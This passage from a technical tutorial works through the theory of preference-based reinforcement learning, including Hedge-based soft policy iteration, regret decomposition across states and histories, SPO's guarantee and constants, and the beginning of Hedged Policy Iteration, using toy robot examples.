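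If the state records the time step, $H$ such rounds are enough for an episode of $H$ steps. The Q-values at the last step do not depend on the policy, so the first greedy update makes the last action optimal, the second makes the action before it optimal, and so on back to the start.

### The performance difference lemma

A short identity explains why a greedy step never lowers the value of any state. It compares two policies using the Q-values of only one of them. For policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that start in the same state $s_1$,

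$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) - V^{\pi}(s_h)\,\big],$$

where the expectation is over the states and actions that $\pi'$ visits. The quantity in brackets is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than the average choice of $\pi$ in that state.

The proof sums $r(s_h, a_h) + V^\pi(s_{h+1}) - V^\pi(s_h)$ over the $H$ steps of a trajectory of $\pi'$. The values of $s_2, \dots, s_H$ cancel, and the value after the last step is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus $V^\pi(s_1)$. Its average is the left-hand side. The average is also the right-hand side, because by definition $r(s_h, a_h) + V^\pi(s_{h+1})$ averages to $Q^\pi(s_h, a_h)$ for a given state and action.

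In the example, let $\pi$ be the uniform policy and $\pi'$ the best policy. Carrying has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.55 = -0.05$ in the kitchen, and turning to the table has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ in the hall. These sum to $0.45$, the difference between the two policies' values, $1$ and $0.55$.

If $\pi'$ is greedy, no term in the sum is negative, since the largest Q-value in a state is at least the average. The identity holds for every starting state, so the greedy policy is at least as good as $\pi$ from each of them. If no action in any state has a positive advantage, no term is positive for any $\pi'$, so $\pi$ is already optimal.

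### Hedge in place of the greedy step

Soft policy iteration keeps the evaluation but replaces the greedy step with a Hedge update in each state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q_t(s,a)}}{\sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q_t(s,b)}},$$

where $Q_t$ contains the Q-values of $\pi_t$. The update in each state is local, but the Q-values bring in the consequences of each action later in the episode. With a learning rate of 1, the robot learns as follows:

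| Round | Hedge: carry | Hedge: table | Value, Hedge | Value, policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.881 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.953 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.982 | 0.852 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

The learner in the kitchen first shifts slightly towards the counter, then reverses once the learner in the hall has improved. In round 2, Hedge is ahead of policy iteration because it still carries the tray almost half the time, while policy iteration has switched completely to the counter. Hedge is behind from round 3 onwards.

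The value rises in every round, and in general it never falls when the reward is fixed. Hedge moves probability towards actions with higher Q-values, so the average of $Q_t(s,\cdot)$ under the new policy is at least $V_t(s)$. Every term in the performance difference lemma is then zero or positive, as it was for the greedy policy. This holds for any positive learning rate.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that the same update is a form of gradient ascent. They use discounted rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its size for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that endless tasks have finite values. The policy has one parameter $\theta(s,a)$ per state and action, and its action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$, a form known as a tabular softmax policy. The ordinary gradient of the value is

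$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in $s$. This gradient is tiny wherever the policy seldom goes. In the tray example, where there is no discounting, suppose the robot carries the tray 1% of the time and turns either way in the hall with equal probability. The gradient for turning to the table is then $0.01 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.0025$, although the advantage is $0.5$.

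The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities in the states that the policy visits. For a softmax table, applying that matrix to a vector $w$ gives

$$d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\Big[w(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, w(s,b)\Big].$$

Setting $w = A/(1-\gamma)$ reproduces the ordinary gradient because advantages average to zero in every state. The natural gradient is therefore $A/(1-\gamma)$, up to a constant in each state that doesn't affect the softmax, and $d(s)$ and $\pi(a \mid s)$ cancel. Adding a multiple of $A$ to the parameters multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that multiple, before normalization. Since $A$ and $Q$ differ only by $V(s)$, which is the same for every action, the result is Hedge on Q-values.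 A natural gradient step size of $\eta$ corresponds to a Hedge learning rate of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$.

### From regret at each state to total regret

Hedge has no advantage over the greedy step in the example above. It becomes useful when the reward changes from round to round, as it does in self-play, where the payoff for a piece of behaviour depends on the current opponent. Let $r_t$ be the reward function in round $t$, and let $Q_t$ and $V_t$ now contain the Q-values and state values of $\pi_t$ under $r_t$. Compare the learner with any fixed policy $\pi^*$, and write $d^*(s)$ for the expected number of visits that $\pi^*$ makes to state $s$ in an episode. By the performance difference lemma, the learner's shortfall in round $t$ is

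$$\sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi_t(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_t(s,a).$$

The weights $d^*(s)$ depend on the comparator and the transitions, and neither changes between rounds. We can therefore add up the rounds separately within each state:

$$\text{total shortfall} = \sum_s d^*(s) \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi_t(a \mid s)\big)\, Q_t(s,a)}_{\text{at most the regret of the local learner at } s}.$$

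The inner sum is the ordinary regret of the local learner at $s$ against one fixed distribution over actions, with the Q-values of that state as payoffs. Hedge keeps this regret small for any sequence of payoffs, including payoffs that change because the other local learners have changed. If every local learner has no regret, the policy as a whole has no regret.

The first five rounds can serve as a check. The best policy would have earned 5 and Hedge earned $3.611$, a shortfall of $1.389$. The learner in the kitchen lost $0.436$ relative to carrying, and the learner in the hall lost $0.954$ relative to choosing the table. The best policy visits both rooms once per episode, so each loss has weight one, and the two add up to the shortfall except for rounding.

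The lemma also holds with the two policies exchanged, but that version weights each state by how often the learner visits it. These weights change every round (the robot enters the hall with probability $0.475$ in round 2 and $0.933$ in round 10), so the sum over rounds would not separate into regrets at single states.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Q-values lie between 0 and $H$. With $n$ actions and a learning rate suited to that range, each local learner has regret at most $H\sqrt{T \log n}$. The weights $d^*(s)$ sum to $H$ because the comparator visits one state per step, so the total regret is at most $H^2\sqrt{T\log n}$. A single Hedge learner over all $n^S$ deterministic policies in a task with $S$ states would have regret at most $H\sqrt{T S \log n}$. Local learners have the smaller bound when $S$ exceeds $H^2$, and they store $nS$ numbers instead of $n^S$.

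### Rewards that change arbitrarily

A variant of the tray example shows how policy iteration can fail without Hedge. The counter gives a reward of $0.4$, the table gives $1$ in odd rounds, and the garden gives $1$ in even rounds. Policy iteration always turns in the direction that gave the reward in the previous round, which is wrong in the current one. Carrying therefore has a Q-value of zero, and from round 3 on the robot takes $0.4$ at the counter. A fixed policy that carries the tray and always turns the same way earns $0.5$ on average. Hedge with a learning rate of $0.1$ keeps the probabilities in the hall close to one half and earns $0.4875$ there, so the learner in the kitchen gradually learns to carry. A smaller learning rate brings the average closer to $0.5$.

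Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, proved that local learners can handle any sequence of rewards, even in a harder setting without episodes, where the learner acts in one long run and the reward function may change after every step. After each step, the learner receives the reward function for all states and actions. It computes the Q-values of its current policy under that function and passes them to the local learners. Since total reward in an endless task can be infinite, these Q-values measure reward relative to the policy's long-run average.

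They first assume, as an idealisation, that each policy immediately earns its long-run average reward. The performance difference lemma then holds with $d^*(s)$ as the long-run share of time the comparator spends in $s$. These shares sum to one, so the total regret is at most the largest regret of any local learner.

In an actual run, the current state also depends on the policies used earlier. If the learner has just switched policies, it may still be in a part of the task where the old one led it. The mixing time $\tau$ measures how quickly this influence fades. For every policy, one step must shrink the difference between any two distributions over states by a factor of at least $e^{-1/\tau}$:

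$$\lVert \mu P^\pi - \mu' P^\pi \rVert_1 \le e^{-1/\tau}\, \lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert_1,$$

where $P^\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. This is a strong condition because it covers every policy, including bad ones. If a robot can stay put in either of two rooms, the policy of always staying put never forgets where it started, and no finite $\tau$ exists.

The mixing time $\tau$ limits the size of the Q-values, since after a few multiples of $\tau$ the policy earns close to its average whatever it did first. It also determines how far the actual distribution over states lags behind the long-run distribution of the current policy. This lag stays small only if the policy changes slowly. Hedge changes it slowly because the probabilities in a state move by a total of at most $\eta$ times the largest Q-value in each round.

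Even-Dar and colleagues stated that the average reward per step falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{3\tau \log n}{T}} + \frac{4\tau}{T}.$$

Neu, György and colleagues, in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, found mistakes in the calculation. Q-values measured against an average can be negative, which the original proof overlooked, and the speed at which the local learners change must scale with the mixing time. Their corrected bound on the total regret over $T$ steps is

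$$4(\tau+1) + \sqrt{2T(2\tau+3)(2\tau^2+6\tau+5)\log n}.$$

For large $\tau$, the bound grows as $\tau^{3/2}$, so the correction also improves on the original $\tau^2$. With two actions and a mixing time of 10, the bound guarantees an average regret below $0.1$ after about 850,000 steps. The bound does not depend directly on the number of states, but a larger task often has a longer mixing time.

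The rewards may depend on the learner's action probabilities but not on the state it actually reaches. An adversary who could see the robot's position could set the reward to $0$ in its current room and $1$ everywhere else, and no learner could then match the total reward of a fixed policy evaluated afterwards on the same rewards. Rewards computed from the current policy's probabilities, as in exact self-play, do not have this problem.

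The learner must know the transitions to compute Q-values, and the transitions must stay fixed. If they change, so do the comparator's weights $d^*(s)$, and the sum over rounds no longer separates. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) describes earlier work on changing transitions whose regret bound grows with the amount of change, and can therefore grow in proportion to $T$. An opponent who influences the transitions causes the same difficulty.

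### The same decomposition in card games

In poker, an opponent's choices do influence which situation a player faces next. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) handles this with a different division between weights and payoffs. Its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, puts a local learner at each information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, such as all deals consistent with her own cards and the betting so far.

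The probability of reaching a situation is the product of factors for the player's own choices, the opponent's choices and the deal of the cards. The opponent's factor changes between rounds, so it cannot be part of a fixed weight. Counterfactual regret minimisation moves it into the payoff, together with the probability of the deal. Each action's payoff is its expected result multiplied by the probability that the opponent and the cards would bring about the situation if the player tried to reach it. The remaining weight is the probability that the comparator's own choices lead there, which is the same in every round. Total regret is again at most a weighted sum of local regrets. When both players use the method in a two-player zero-sum game, their average policies approach a solution of the game. Zinkevich and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of limit Texas Hold'em with up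 to $10^{12}$ states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

The local learners don't have to use Hedge. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes regret matching as another common choice. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to its positive regret so far. The paper also assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done, so only one sequence of a player's own actions can lead to each of that player's information sets.

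This assumption lets us write the average policy as a single policy. At each information set, the average must weight each iterate by the probability that the iterate's own earlier choices lead there. In the tray example, the robot enters the hall more often in later rounds, when it is also more likely to turn to the table. Over the first five rounds, the correct probability of turning to the table is $0.824$, whereas a plain average of the five probabilities gives $0.809$.

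### Rates for a fixed reward

When the reward does not change, the regret bounds guarantee an average gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, but soft policy iteration does better. For rewards between 0 and 1, a uniform starting policy and a natural-gradient step size of $\eta$, Agarwal and colleagues proved that the value after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$V^* - V_T \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\, T},$$

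where $V^*$ is the best possible value. If $\eta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log n$, a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ rounds, whatever the number of states or actions.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma and substitutes the Hedge update for the advantages. The gap in round $t$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s \,\|\, \pi_{t,s}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s \,\|\, \pi_{t+1,s}) + \log Z_t(s)\Big],$$

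where $d^*$ is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in each state, $\pi_{t,s}$ is the policy's distribution over actions in state $s$, and $Z_t(s)$ is the sum that renormalises the probabilities when the update uses advantages. Over $T$ rounds the KL terms cancel in pairs and leave at most $\log n$. In the usual regret proof the remaining terms cost up to a constant times $\eta^2$ each, which produces the square root. With a fixed reward, a large $\log Z_t$ also means that the value has risen by a corresponding amount, and the value can rise by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ altogether. The sum of these terms therefore stays bounded however many rounds there are. Because the value never falls, the last iterate is at least as good as the average of all of them.

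Policy iteration is even faster. The greedy policy does at least as well as acting optimally for one step and then following the old policy. Any gap then starts at the next step, where it is discounted by $\gamma$, so each round multiplies the largest gap in any state by at most $\gamma$. After $T$ rounds, that gap is at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Agarwal and colleagues list the looser $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)^2$, without constants, in a comparison that also covers approximate methods. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a target gap of $0.1$, policy iteration needs at most 44 rounds, while the bound for the natural gradient is 2,000.

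*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that the ordinary gradient also reaches the best policy at a rate of order $1/T$ when the starting distribution includes every state. However, the constants in that rate depend on the problem and the starting policy, according to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025).

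Raising the learning rate does not turn Hedge into policy iteration, because Hedge adds up the Q-values of all past rounds, while policy iteration's greedy step uses only the latest. Suppose the counter in the original example gives a reward of $0.9$. In round 1, carrying scores $0.4$ less than the counter. From round 2, a Hedge learner with a very large learning rate turns to the table almost every time, and carrying scores $0.1$ more in each round. The total does not favour carrying until round 7, whereas policy iteration carries the tray from round 3. Adding up past rounds only causes delay when the reward is fixed, but it also stops Hedge from switching to whichever action did best in the last round when rewards alternate.

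## SPO: a Hedge learner at every history

Swamy and colleagues built the theoretical version of SPO on soft policy iteration because local Hedge learners can handle the changing rewards of self-play. They changed it to recompute the reward from the oracle's answers in every round and to place a local learner at each history instead of at each state. The algorithm applies to episodes with a fixed number of steps $H$, and the oracle compares whole trajectories.

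### One round of the algorithm

Suppose a robot turns left (L) or right (R) at each of two junctions, and the state at the second junction doesn't record the first turn. The four routes are LL, LR, RL and RR. The oracle always prefers LL to RR, RR to LR, and LR to LL, so its preferences among these three routes form a cycle. It also always prefers each of them to RL. The minimax winner takes LL, LR and RR with probability one third each and never takes RL.

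The robot can face a choice at three histories: at the first junction, at the second junction after turning left, and at the second junction after turning right. SPO gives each history its own Hedge learner, which starts with equal probabilities.

Every round begins by turning the oracle's answers into a reward. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is its average margin against a trajectory $\xi'$ from the current policy:

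$$r_t(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi' \sim \pi_t}\big[M(\xi, \xi')\big].$$

In round 1 the robot takes each route a quarter of the time, so the reward of a route is the average of its row of margins:

| Route | against LL | against LR | against RL | against RR | Reward in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | $0$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+0.25$ |
| LR | $+1$ | $0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+0.25$ |
| RL | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $-0.75$ |
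| RR | $-1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $0$ | $+0.25$ |

The next step computes the Q-value of every action at every history, working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step an action completes the trajectory, so its Q-value is the reward of that trajectory. At an earlier history $\phi$ that ends in state $s$, the Q-value averages over the next state and over the current policy's next action:

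$$Q_t(\phi, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{a'} \pi_t(a' \mid \phi')\, Q_t(\phi', a'),$$

where $P$ contains the transition probabilities and $\phi'$ is the history $\phi$ extended by $a$ and $s'$. The algorithm then subtracts the policy's average Q-value at the history to get the advantage $A_t(\phi, a)$, and applies Hedge:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid \phi) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid \phi)\, e^{\eta A_t(\phi, a)}.$$

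As in soft policy iteration with a fixed reward, using the Q-value itself would give the same probabilities. With a learning rate of 1, round 1 changes the three learners as follows:

| History | Action | Q-value | Advantage | Probability in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | L | $+0.25$ | $+0.25$ | $0.622$ |
| | R | $-0.25$ | $-0.25$ | $0.378$ |
| Second junction, after L | L | $+0.25$ | $0$ | $0.500$ |
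| | R | $+0.25$ | $0$ | $0.500$ |
| Second junction, after R | L | $-0.75$ | $-0.50$ | $0.269$ |
| | R | $+0.25$ | $+0.50$ | $0.731$ |

The robot now takes RL about 10% of the time, down from 25%. Under the new policy, LR earns the highest reward, $+0.137$, because it beats LL and loses to RR, and LL is now more likely than RR. The optimality gap of the iterate falls from $0.25$ to $0.137$.

Swamy and colleagues describe $r_t$ as a reward model that depends on the policy. Within a round it is an ordinary reward, and a standard method could maximise it. Fully maximising it each round would bring back the endless cycling of best responses, so SPO takes one small Hedge step and then recomputes the reward. After $T$ rounds it returns the average policy, which draws one of the iterates at random and follows it for the whole episode.

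### Why each history needs its own learner

A learner at each state would take much less computation, but each learner can have no regret while the policy as a whole has high regret. The diner who likes deliveries with exactly one running leg is an example. Suppose the tray stays level however the robot moves, and the oracle prefers such a delivery to any other, with all other comparisons tied. One learner is in the kitchen and one is in the hall, and both start at one half.

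In the hall, running produces a preferred delivery only if the robot walked the first leg, and walking does so only if it ran the first leg. Each happens half the time, so both actions have a Q-value of zero. The same holds in the kitchen. Neither learner ever changes its action probabilities, and neither has any regret. Yet the policy "walk, then run" has a margin of $+0.5$ against their combined policy in every round, so it wins 75% of comparisons.

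Separate learners for the two histories in the hall solve this at once. After walking, running has a Q-value of $+0.5$ and walking has $-0.5$, and after running the numbers are reversed. (A slightly uneven start would also break the tie here, but under other preferences learners at states can settle on a pair of actions that neither can improve alone.)

The local-regret reduction fails with one learner per state because it uses the same Q-values for the learner and the comparator, the policy the learner is compared with. The Q-value of an action in the hall depends on how the robot got there, so a learner at the hall can only use an average over histories. The current policy sets the weights in that average, but the comparator may reach the hall through quite different histories. A learner at a single history doesn't need an average. If we treat each history as a state, the task becomes an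 ordinary decision process whose only reward comes at the end, and the reduction applies unchanged.

A second reason for using histories is that some policies depend on them. In the junction example, a robot that takes LL, LR and RR equally often must turn left about half the time after a left turn and never after a right turn. A Markov policy cannot do this. The best one turns left with probability $0.618$ at the first junction and $0.447$ at the second, with an optimality gap of $\sqrt5 - 2$, or about $0.236$. For every Markov policy, some opponent therefore wins at least 61.8% of comparisons, however long training lasts.

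SPO's guarantee covers history-dependent policies, but the version with neural networks uses Markov ones, an approximation that Colaço Carr and colleagues call unjustified. The original paper also defines policies inconsistently, as functions of the state in its set-up and as functions of the history in the proof of the guarantee.

States and histories are the same when each state contains the whole record, as when a language model writes a text one token at a time and the state is the text so far.

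### The guarantee

Swamy and colleagues proved that with a suitable learning rate, the average policy after $T$ rounds has a two-sided gap of at most

$$8H\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{T}},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. The proof combines the local-regret reduction with the theorem that a single no-regret learner is enough in self-play.

Take any opponent $\pi$, which may depend on the history, and let $d(\phi)$ be the probability that it reaches history $\phi$. Its average reward in round $t$ is its margin against $\pi_t$, by the definition of $r_t$. The average reward of $\pi_t$ is its margin against itself, which is zero. The difference between the two is therefore just $M(\pi, \pi_t)$, and the performance difference lemma on histories gives

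$$M(\pi, \pi_t) = \sum_\phi d(\phi) \sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid \phi) - \pi_t(a \mid \phi)\big)\, Q_t(\phi, a).$$

As in the reduction for states, the weights $d(\phi)$ stay fixed, so summing over rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T M(\pi, \pi_t) \;\le\; \sum_\phi d(\phi)\, \text{Regret}_\phi(T) \;\le\; H \max_\phi \text{Regret}_\phi(T).$$

The second inequality holds because the weights again sum to $H$.

The left-hand side is $T$ times the opponent's margin against the average policy $\bar\pi$, since $\bar\pi$ behaves like each iterate with probability $1/T$. Dividing by $T$ gives

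$$M(\pi, \bar\pi) \;\le\; \frac{H}{T} \max_\phi \text{Regret}_\phi(T).$$

This holds for every opponent, so the right-hand side bounds the optimality gap. Every Q-value lies between $-1$ and $1$, and Swamy and colleagues bound the regret of each local learner by $4\sqrt{T \log n}$. The optimality gap is then at most $4H\sqrt{\log n / T}$, and the two-sided gap is twice that.

The horizon $H$ appears only once in this bound because a whole trajectory is worth at most 1, however long it is. The corresponding bound for rewards between 0 and 1 at every step grew as $H^2$ because the Q-values could be as large as $H$.

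The number of histories does not appear in the bound. For counterfactual regret minimisation with regret matching, Zinkevich and colleagues proved a bound proportional to the number of information sets, because it adds up the positive local regrets without weighting them by the comparator's probability of reaching each set. They add that for poker a sharper analysis removes the dependence on how finely one groups the cards. In SPO, the two policies act in separate copies of the task and interact only when the oracle compares their trajectories. An opponent can therefore change the reward but not the probability of reaching a history, so the proof can keep that probability as a fixed weight.

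### How loose the constant is

The factor of 8 is larger than Hedge requires. The short proof given earlier for payoffs in $[-1, 1]$ bounds the regret by $2\sqrt{T \log n}$, which already halves the factor to 4. Hoeffding's lemma improves the $\eta^2$ that each round contributes in that proof. For a random quantity $x$ that varies over an interval of width $w$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta x}\big] \;\le\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}[x] + \frac{\eta^2 w^2}{8}.$$

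Payoffs in $[-1, 1]$ have $w = 2$, so the extra term is $\eta^2/2$ and the regret is at most

$$\frac{\log n}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The best learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{2 \log n / T}$, which gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\log n}$. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the textbook theorem for losses in any range $[0, L]$, and setting $L = 2$ gives the same bound. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) derives a bound of $\sqrt{T \log n / 2}$ for losses between 0 and 1. SPO's proof converts Q-values to such losses by taking $(1 - Q)/2$. This halves the differences between actions, so converting back doubles the bound to $\sqrt{2T\log n}$.

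Simpler proofs give intermediate constants. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, first proves $\sqrt{2T\log n}$ for losses and leaves the tighter bound as an exercise. On the scale of Q-values, the simpler result becomes $2\sqrt{2T\log n}$. The table applies each bound to a task with ten steps and four actions, with a target of $0.1$ for the two-sided gap:

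| Source of the regret bound | Regret of one local learner | Two-sided gap | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | $4\sqrt{T\log n}$ | $8H\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | 887,000 |
| Simpler proof in the lecture notes | $2.83\sqrt{T\log n}$ | $5.66H\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | 444,000 |
| Short proof given earlier | $2\sqrt{T\log n}$ | $4H\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | 222,000 |
| De Rooij and colleagues | $1.41\sqrt{T\log n}$ | $2.83H\sqrt{\log n/T}$ | 111,000 |

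The algorithm is the same in every row apart from its learning rate, and the tightest analysis requires one eighth as many rounds as the published one. A two-sided gap of $0.1$ corresponds to an optimality gap of $0.05$, which means that no opponent wins more than 52.5% of comparisons. The looser target of a $0.1$ optimality gap takes about 27,700 rounds with the tightest constant.

For 111,000 rounds the recommended learning rate is $0.005$, so the worked example, which uses a rate of 1, greatly exaggerates each step. Choosing the rate this way requires knowing $T$ in advance. De Rooij and colleagues describe one alternative, the doubling trick, which runs Hedge for a set number of rounds, then restarts it for twice as many rounds with a smaller learning rate. The doubling trick worsens the constant in the regret bound.

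Their own method, AdaHedge, lowers the learning rate as training proceeds. In each round it measures the difference between Hedge's loss and the single loss that, if every action incurred it, would shrink the total weight by the same factor. It adds up these differences and sets the next learning rate to $\log n$ divided by the running total. The leading term of its worst-case regret is about 1.4 times that of Hedge with the best fixed rate.

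SPO's published analysis uses one fixed learning rate at every history, but the proof only requires each local learner to have low regret, so the rates may differ between histories. At some histories the outcome is nearly settled and the Q-values hardly differ, while at others a single action decides the comparison. AdaHedge could suit SPO because its probabilities do not change if we rescale all the payoffs, so a learner at a nearly settled history would not have to use a rate meant for payoffs between $-1$ and $1$.

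### Turning the average into a single policy

The guarantee applies to the average policy. We could play this policy by storing all $T$ iterates and drawing one, but that would take $T$ times the memory. A single history-dependent policy can behave the same way, but we can't get it by simply averaging the iterates' action probabilities at each history.

Suppose the junction example has two iterates, one that always turns left and one that always turns right. Drawing one at random gives LL or RR, each half the time, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives each of the four routes a quarter of the time.

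The rule that Zinkevich and colleagues use in card games corrects this by weighting each iterate by the probability that its own earlier choices lead to the history. Let $\rho_t(\phi)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi_t$ gave to the robot's own actions along $\phi$, with $\rho_t = 1$ at the start of an episode. The correct average is then

$$\bar\pi(a \mid \phi) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^T \rho_t(\phi)\, \pi_t(a \mid \phi)}{\sum_{t=1}^T \rho_t(\phi)}.$$

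In the example, only the first iterate has weight after a left turn, so the robot turns left again. After a right turn, it turns right again. The robot takes routes LL and RR with probability one half each, as it should.

To see that the formula works in general, multiply the averaged probabilities along a trajectory. At the first step the product is the plain average of the iterates' probabilities. At each later step the denominator cancels the product so far, which leaves

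$$\bar\rho(\phi, a) = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \rho_t(\phi)\, \pi_t(a \mid \phi).$$

The single policy therefore chooses every sequence of actions with the same probability as a randomly drawn iterate. The transition probabilities are the same for all iterates, so they don't affect the weights. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) points out that in sequence form, where a policy is a table of the products $\rho(\phi, a)$ instead of action probabilities, the correct average is the plain average. An implementation can therefore keep one running total for each history and action and divide at the end.

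Averaging the iterates' action probabilities at each history can lose the minimax winner that training found. Suppose the iterates are "always left", "always right" and "left, then right", in equal numbers. Choosing one of them at random gives the minimax winner of the junction example, with a gap of zero. Averaging their action probabilities at each history instead gives LL, LR, RL and RR with probabilities $\tfrac29$, $\tfrac49$, $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac29$. RR then beats the averaged policy by a margin of $\tfrac13$, since it beats LR and RL and loses only to LL.

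Swamy and colleagues justify replacing a mixture with a single policy by the convexity of the set of policies, which they derive from the convexity of the action probabilities at each history. That property only ensures that the plain average is also a policy. Their conclusion still holds for history-dependent policies, because a history includes the robot's earlier actions and so determines $\rho_t(\phi)$. It fails for Markov policies, which cannot reproduce the mixture of LL and RR.

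### The cost of exact updates

The bound on the number of rounds does not account for the work in each round. With $S$ states and $n$ actions, there can be up to $S(Sn)^{h-1}$ histories at step $h$. For ten states and four actions, that is 10 at the first step, 400 at the second, 16,000 at the third and about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ at the tenth. Full two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, according to Zinkevich and colleagues, so this small ten-step task can have over eight times as many histories, each with its own learner. Storing the action probabilities for all ten steps at four bytes each would take about 43 petabytes.

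Computing the reward takes even more computation. There are about $10^{16}$ complete trajectories, and computing $r_t$ for all of them requires the oracle's answers on more than $10^{31}$ pairs. These answers do not change between rounds, so the algorithm needs to query each pair only once, but it must average the answers again whenever the policy changes.

These counts assume that every state can follow every other. If transitions are deterministic and the episode always starts in the same state, the actions alone determine the history, so there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible histories at step ten.

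The number of learners also falls if the oracle's answer depends only on a summary of the trajectory that we can update step by step. The diner, for example, cares only about how many legs the robot has run. Adding that count to the state makes the reward a function of the final state and action, so one learner for each combination of state and count is enough. With ten states and ten steps, there are at most 100 combinations at the last step. The bound still covers opponents that use the full history, because remembering more gives no advantage once the state contains everything that affects the reward. But we have to know the right summary beforehand, which is unlikely when the oracle is a person or a large preference model.

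In card games, sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for each round. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar poker hands to obtain a smaller game with 57 million information sets. They dealt one random set of cards per iteration, so they needed to update only 6,378 information sets each time, and a single processor core completed about 750 iterations per second. After two billion iterations, the best opponent within the smaller game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy.

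SPO's theorem for histories does not cover such shortcuts, because it assumes that every Q-value is exact in every round. Exact Q-values require known transition probabilities and an oracle that returns the true margin rather than one rater's verdict. The theorem also requires updates at histories the policy hardly ever reaches, since an opponent might reach them often. A million sampled episodes of the ten-step task would reach at most a million of its step-ten histories, fewer than one in two billion.

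## Hedged Policy Iteration: one learner per state for tasks without a fixed end

SPO needs so many learners because its oracle compares complete trajectories, which means the value of an action can depend on everything before it. A task without a fixed end has no complete trajectories to compare. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of conversations with a language model, which rarely end after a known number of turns. HPI's oracle compares single moments instead, so one Hedge learner per state is enough, even against opponents whose actions depend on the whole history.

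### The Markov decision contest

A Markov decision contest is a Markov decision process with a preference margin in place of the reward. The margin $M((s,a),(s',a'))$ compares taking action $a$ in state $s$ with taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. Its largest absolute value is $M_{\max}$.

Suppose a household robot works around the clock. When it is ready, it can run, walk or creep. Half the time, a run drains the battery and the robot spends the next step charging. Otherwise it stays ready. The household prefers running to walking, walking to creeping, and creeping to running because running is noisy. It prefers any of these to a robot on its charger:

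| | against run | against walk | against creep | against charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | $0$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| walk | $-1$ | $0$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| creep | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $+1$ |
| charge | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

The occupancy measure $x^\pi(s,a)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the long-run share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$x^\pi(s,a) = \lim_{N\to\infty} \frac1N \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \Pr(s_k = s,\, a_k = a).$$

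A robot that always runs when ready spends two thirds of its time running and one third charging. The contest judges two policies by drawing a random moment from each one's long run and comparing the two moments:

$$\bar M(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\big[M(z,z')\big] \quad \text{with independent draws } z \sim x^{\pi} \text{ and } z' \sim x^{\pi'}.$$

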